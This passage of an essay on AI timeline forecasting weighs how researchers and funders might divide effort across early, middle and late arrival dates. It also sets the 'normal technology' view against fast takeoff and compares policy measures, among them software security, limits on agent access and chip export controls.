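How much effort a date deserves depends on its probability as well as its leverage. As a rough guide, Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 implies a 28% chance of AI at the level of top experts during the current US presidential term, 48% during the next two terms, and 24% later. The table treats these periods as the early, middle and late dates, although automated AI R&D would probably come somewhat before AI of that level. The risk reduction figures are invented to fit Forethought's reasoning and are in arbitrary units.

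| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 28% | 48% | 24% |
| Value of a future without takeover (early = 1) | 1 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Risk a researcher's work would remove | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Researcher: all three multiplied** | **0.56** | **0.67** | **0.10** |
| Risk a funder's grant would remove | 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 |
| **Funder: all three multiplied** | **0.14** | **0.67** | **0.13** |

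The researcher has more leverage on the early date, but the middle date is a slightly better target for her because it is more likely. A small change in the probabilities would reverse that ranking. She should prefer the early date if it is at least 0.7 times as likely as the middle one, while the funder should prefer it only if it is at least 2.8 times as likely.

Suppose that, after the news of November 2026, the probabilities of the early, middle and late dates are 55%, 30% and 15%. The researcher's results become 1.10, 0.42 and 0.06, so she should clearly prepare for an early arrival. The funder's become 0.28, 0.42 and 0.08, so the middle date is still best for grants. Two people can agree on these probabilities and both be right to prepare for different dates.

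Researchers in a field should divide their work among the dates rather than all choose the one with the highest figure. If returns are logarithmic and each date has received equal work so far, the best division is in proportion to the results in the table. With the original probabilities, about 42% of the researchers would prepare for the early date, 51% for the middle one and 7% for the late one.

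### Planning for the whole range

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord makes a broader case for dividing effort. He argues that people should give serious weight to a wide range of dates instead of choosing between "short" and "long" timelines. Well-informed experts disagree, and anyone who adopts a narrow range has to assume that many of them are wrong. Many of those experts are also very unsure. Kokotajlo is known for early dates, but in early 2026 he gave a 10% chance that AI would reach the level of top experts by 2027 and another 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years. Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% range runs from three to 100 years.

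A single date can also mislead the public. If a forecaster says 2030, most people will take it as a promise and complain if nothing has happened by 2031. A minister who hears the whole range may instead choose whichever date suits the government. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Waiting for certainty is no better, because by the time it comes there will probably be time only for hurried responses.

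He wants governments, universities and civil society to do more to prepare for an early arrival, because the world would be least ready for it. But he suspects that people already working on AI risk may be betting on an early arrival when they should only be insuring against it, although he says it is hard to know what the whole field is doing.

The later AI arrives, the less the world will resemble today's. By 2035 other companies might lead the industry, China might have overtaken the West in making chips or invaded Taiwan, and high unemployment might have made voters far more supportive of regulating AI. People who had warned of imminent danger might have lost credibility. Plans for later dates should therefore depend less on who runs today's companies and governments, and planners should be less willing to compromise their values to please those leaders.

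Some of the best projects also take years. Giving What We Can, which Ord and MacAskill founded in 2009 to encourage people to give more to effective charities, now has over 10,000 members. Ord once thought it was too late to write another book, since a book takes about five years to have much effect. But he gives transformative AI only about a one in five chance of arriving in that time, so the book would keep roughly 80% of its expected value. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be the best about half the time after accounting for the chance that AI arrives early.

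That guess is much less safe after November 2026. Someone who now gives AI a 60% chance of arriving within five years should expect the book to keep only 40% of its value. The book is still the best choice if, before that discount, it would do three times as much good as the next option, but not if it would do only twice as much. Ord adds that direct work on AI safety is more valuable now, while few people are doing it, so the quicker option may be better than it first appears.

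A successful slowdown would also change this calculation. The forecasts for 2027 assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. If governments did, long projects would have time to produce results, and the people in charge, unlike those in Forethought's late scenario, would already have agreed to act on the danger. The value of work with a long delay therefore depends partly on whether today's campaigns for pacing AI succeed.

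Forethought gives examples of work for each part of a portfolio. Detailed plans that use existing safety techniques are most useful if AI comes soon. Reaching school students, supporting candidates for junior political office and building an AI safety community in China are more useful if it comes later. Researchers who prepare for an early date can move to other problems if that date passes. But some long projects can't wait until then, because a student who starts ten years from now won't have ten years of experience if AI arrives in 2037.

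### What if AI is a normal technology?

All of these plans assume that takeoff will happen at some point. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI will change the world more like electricity did, through decades of gradual use. They restated this view in September 2025 in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. Because they reject fast takeoff, they see no need to plan for what comes after this gradual change. If AI does develop gradually, they think people will be better able to prepare for whatever follows.

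In slides for the talk *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separates the stages between an invention and its full effect. Researchers first develop a method, such as the language model. Companies then build products with it, such as a code editor. Early users try the products on simple tasks, and eventually people and organisations change how they work. Each stage can hold back the next, and a test of the model doesn't show whether the product is useful. A hospital may have access to an excellent diagnostic model for years before it changes its procedures, trains its doctors and satisfies its regulator.

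The survey by Sacher and colleagues somewhat supports this. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% said that a task well suited to AI took a quarter of the usual time or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic staff. Access to AI alone is evidently not enough to get the most from it, although the two groups also do different jobs and may use different models.

The same figures suggest that the argument from slow adoption is weakest for AI research. A company that develops AI is also one of its keenest users, and it needs no regulator's permission to let AI run experiments. Automated AI R&D could therefore arrive while hospitals and banks are still working out how to use much older models. METR's finding of faster progress inside Anthropic is hard to explain if slow adoption holds back AI research. But it doesn't show that the resulting systems would quickly transform the rest of the economy.

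*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects instead that slow change can still be unlike anything that came before. If AI systems took over most decisions in government and business during the next 40 years, people could lose control without a sudden takeoff. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that gradual change gives people many chances to correct their mistakes. Whether people would take those chances depends partly on how power had shifted in the meantime.

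### What is worth doing on every view?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, recommend policies that make society more resilient and reduce uncertainty about AI. They also favour ordinary engineering controls, including audits, monitoring, fail-safes and "least privilege" (giving a system only the access its task requires). Many people who fear an early takeover also support these measures. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose relying on nonproliferation, meaning limits on who can have powerful AI, because they think it concentrates power and creates single points of failure.

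The table compares some measures on three views of the future. The last column applies their reasoning to measures they may not have considered.

| Measure | If automated AI R&D comes in 2027 | If it comes after 2035 | If AI is a normal technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix flaws in important software | Helps within months | Helps, but needs repeating | Protects against ordinary hackers |
| Limit and monitor what AI agents can access | Makes it harder for untrusted research agents to do damage | Gives people practice before stronger agents arrive | Prevents costly accidents |
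| Require companies to report measurements and incidents | May reveal a takeoff in time to respond | Gives forecasters years of data | Shows which uses cause harm |
| Stockpile protective equipment | Mostly too late for large new stocks | Ready in time if work starts soon | Useful in any pandemic |
| Train students in AI safety | Too late for nearly all of them | Could help a great deal | Useful if they learn general safety engineering |
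| Restrict sales of advanced chips | Could buy time | Works less well if other countries make their own | Concentrates power for little benefit |

The first three measures have some value in every column, so they are a sensible start for a government that can't decide which forecasters to believe. Restricting chips could be essential to a plan for slowing AI down, but on the normal-technology view it would do harm, so its supporters have to defend their view of takeoff as well as the policy.

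A measure that helps only in some cases can be better than one that helps in every case. Suppose a grant to fix software flaws does one unit of good whatever happens, and a grant to prepare emergency controls for AI researchers does five units if automated AI R&D comes by 2027 and none otherwise. The second grant does more good in expectation if the chance of automated AI R&D by 2027 is above 20%. Many forecasters now put that chance well above 20%, so a funder who paid only for measures that help in every case would leave out some of the most valuable work.

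The safer measures have a political advantage, though. Legislators could all vote for better software security and incident reports, whether they expect superintelligence next year, expect it in 2050 or think the idea makes no sense. Emergency controls for AI researchers would probably have to come from a foundation or an AI company, which can act on a forecast that most voters don't share.
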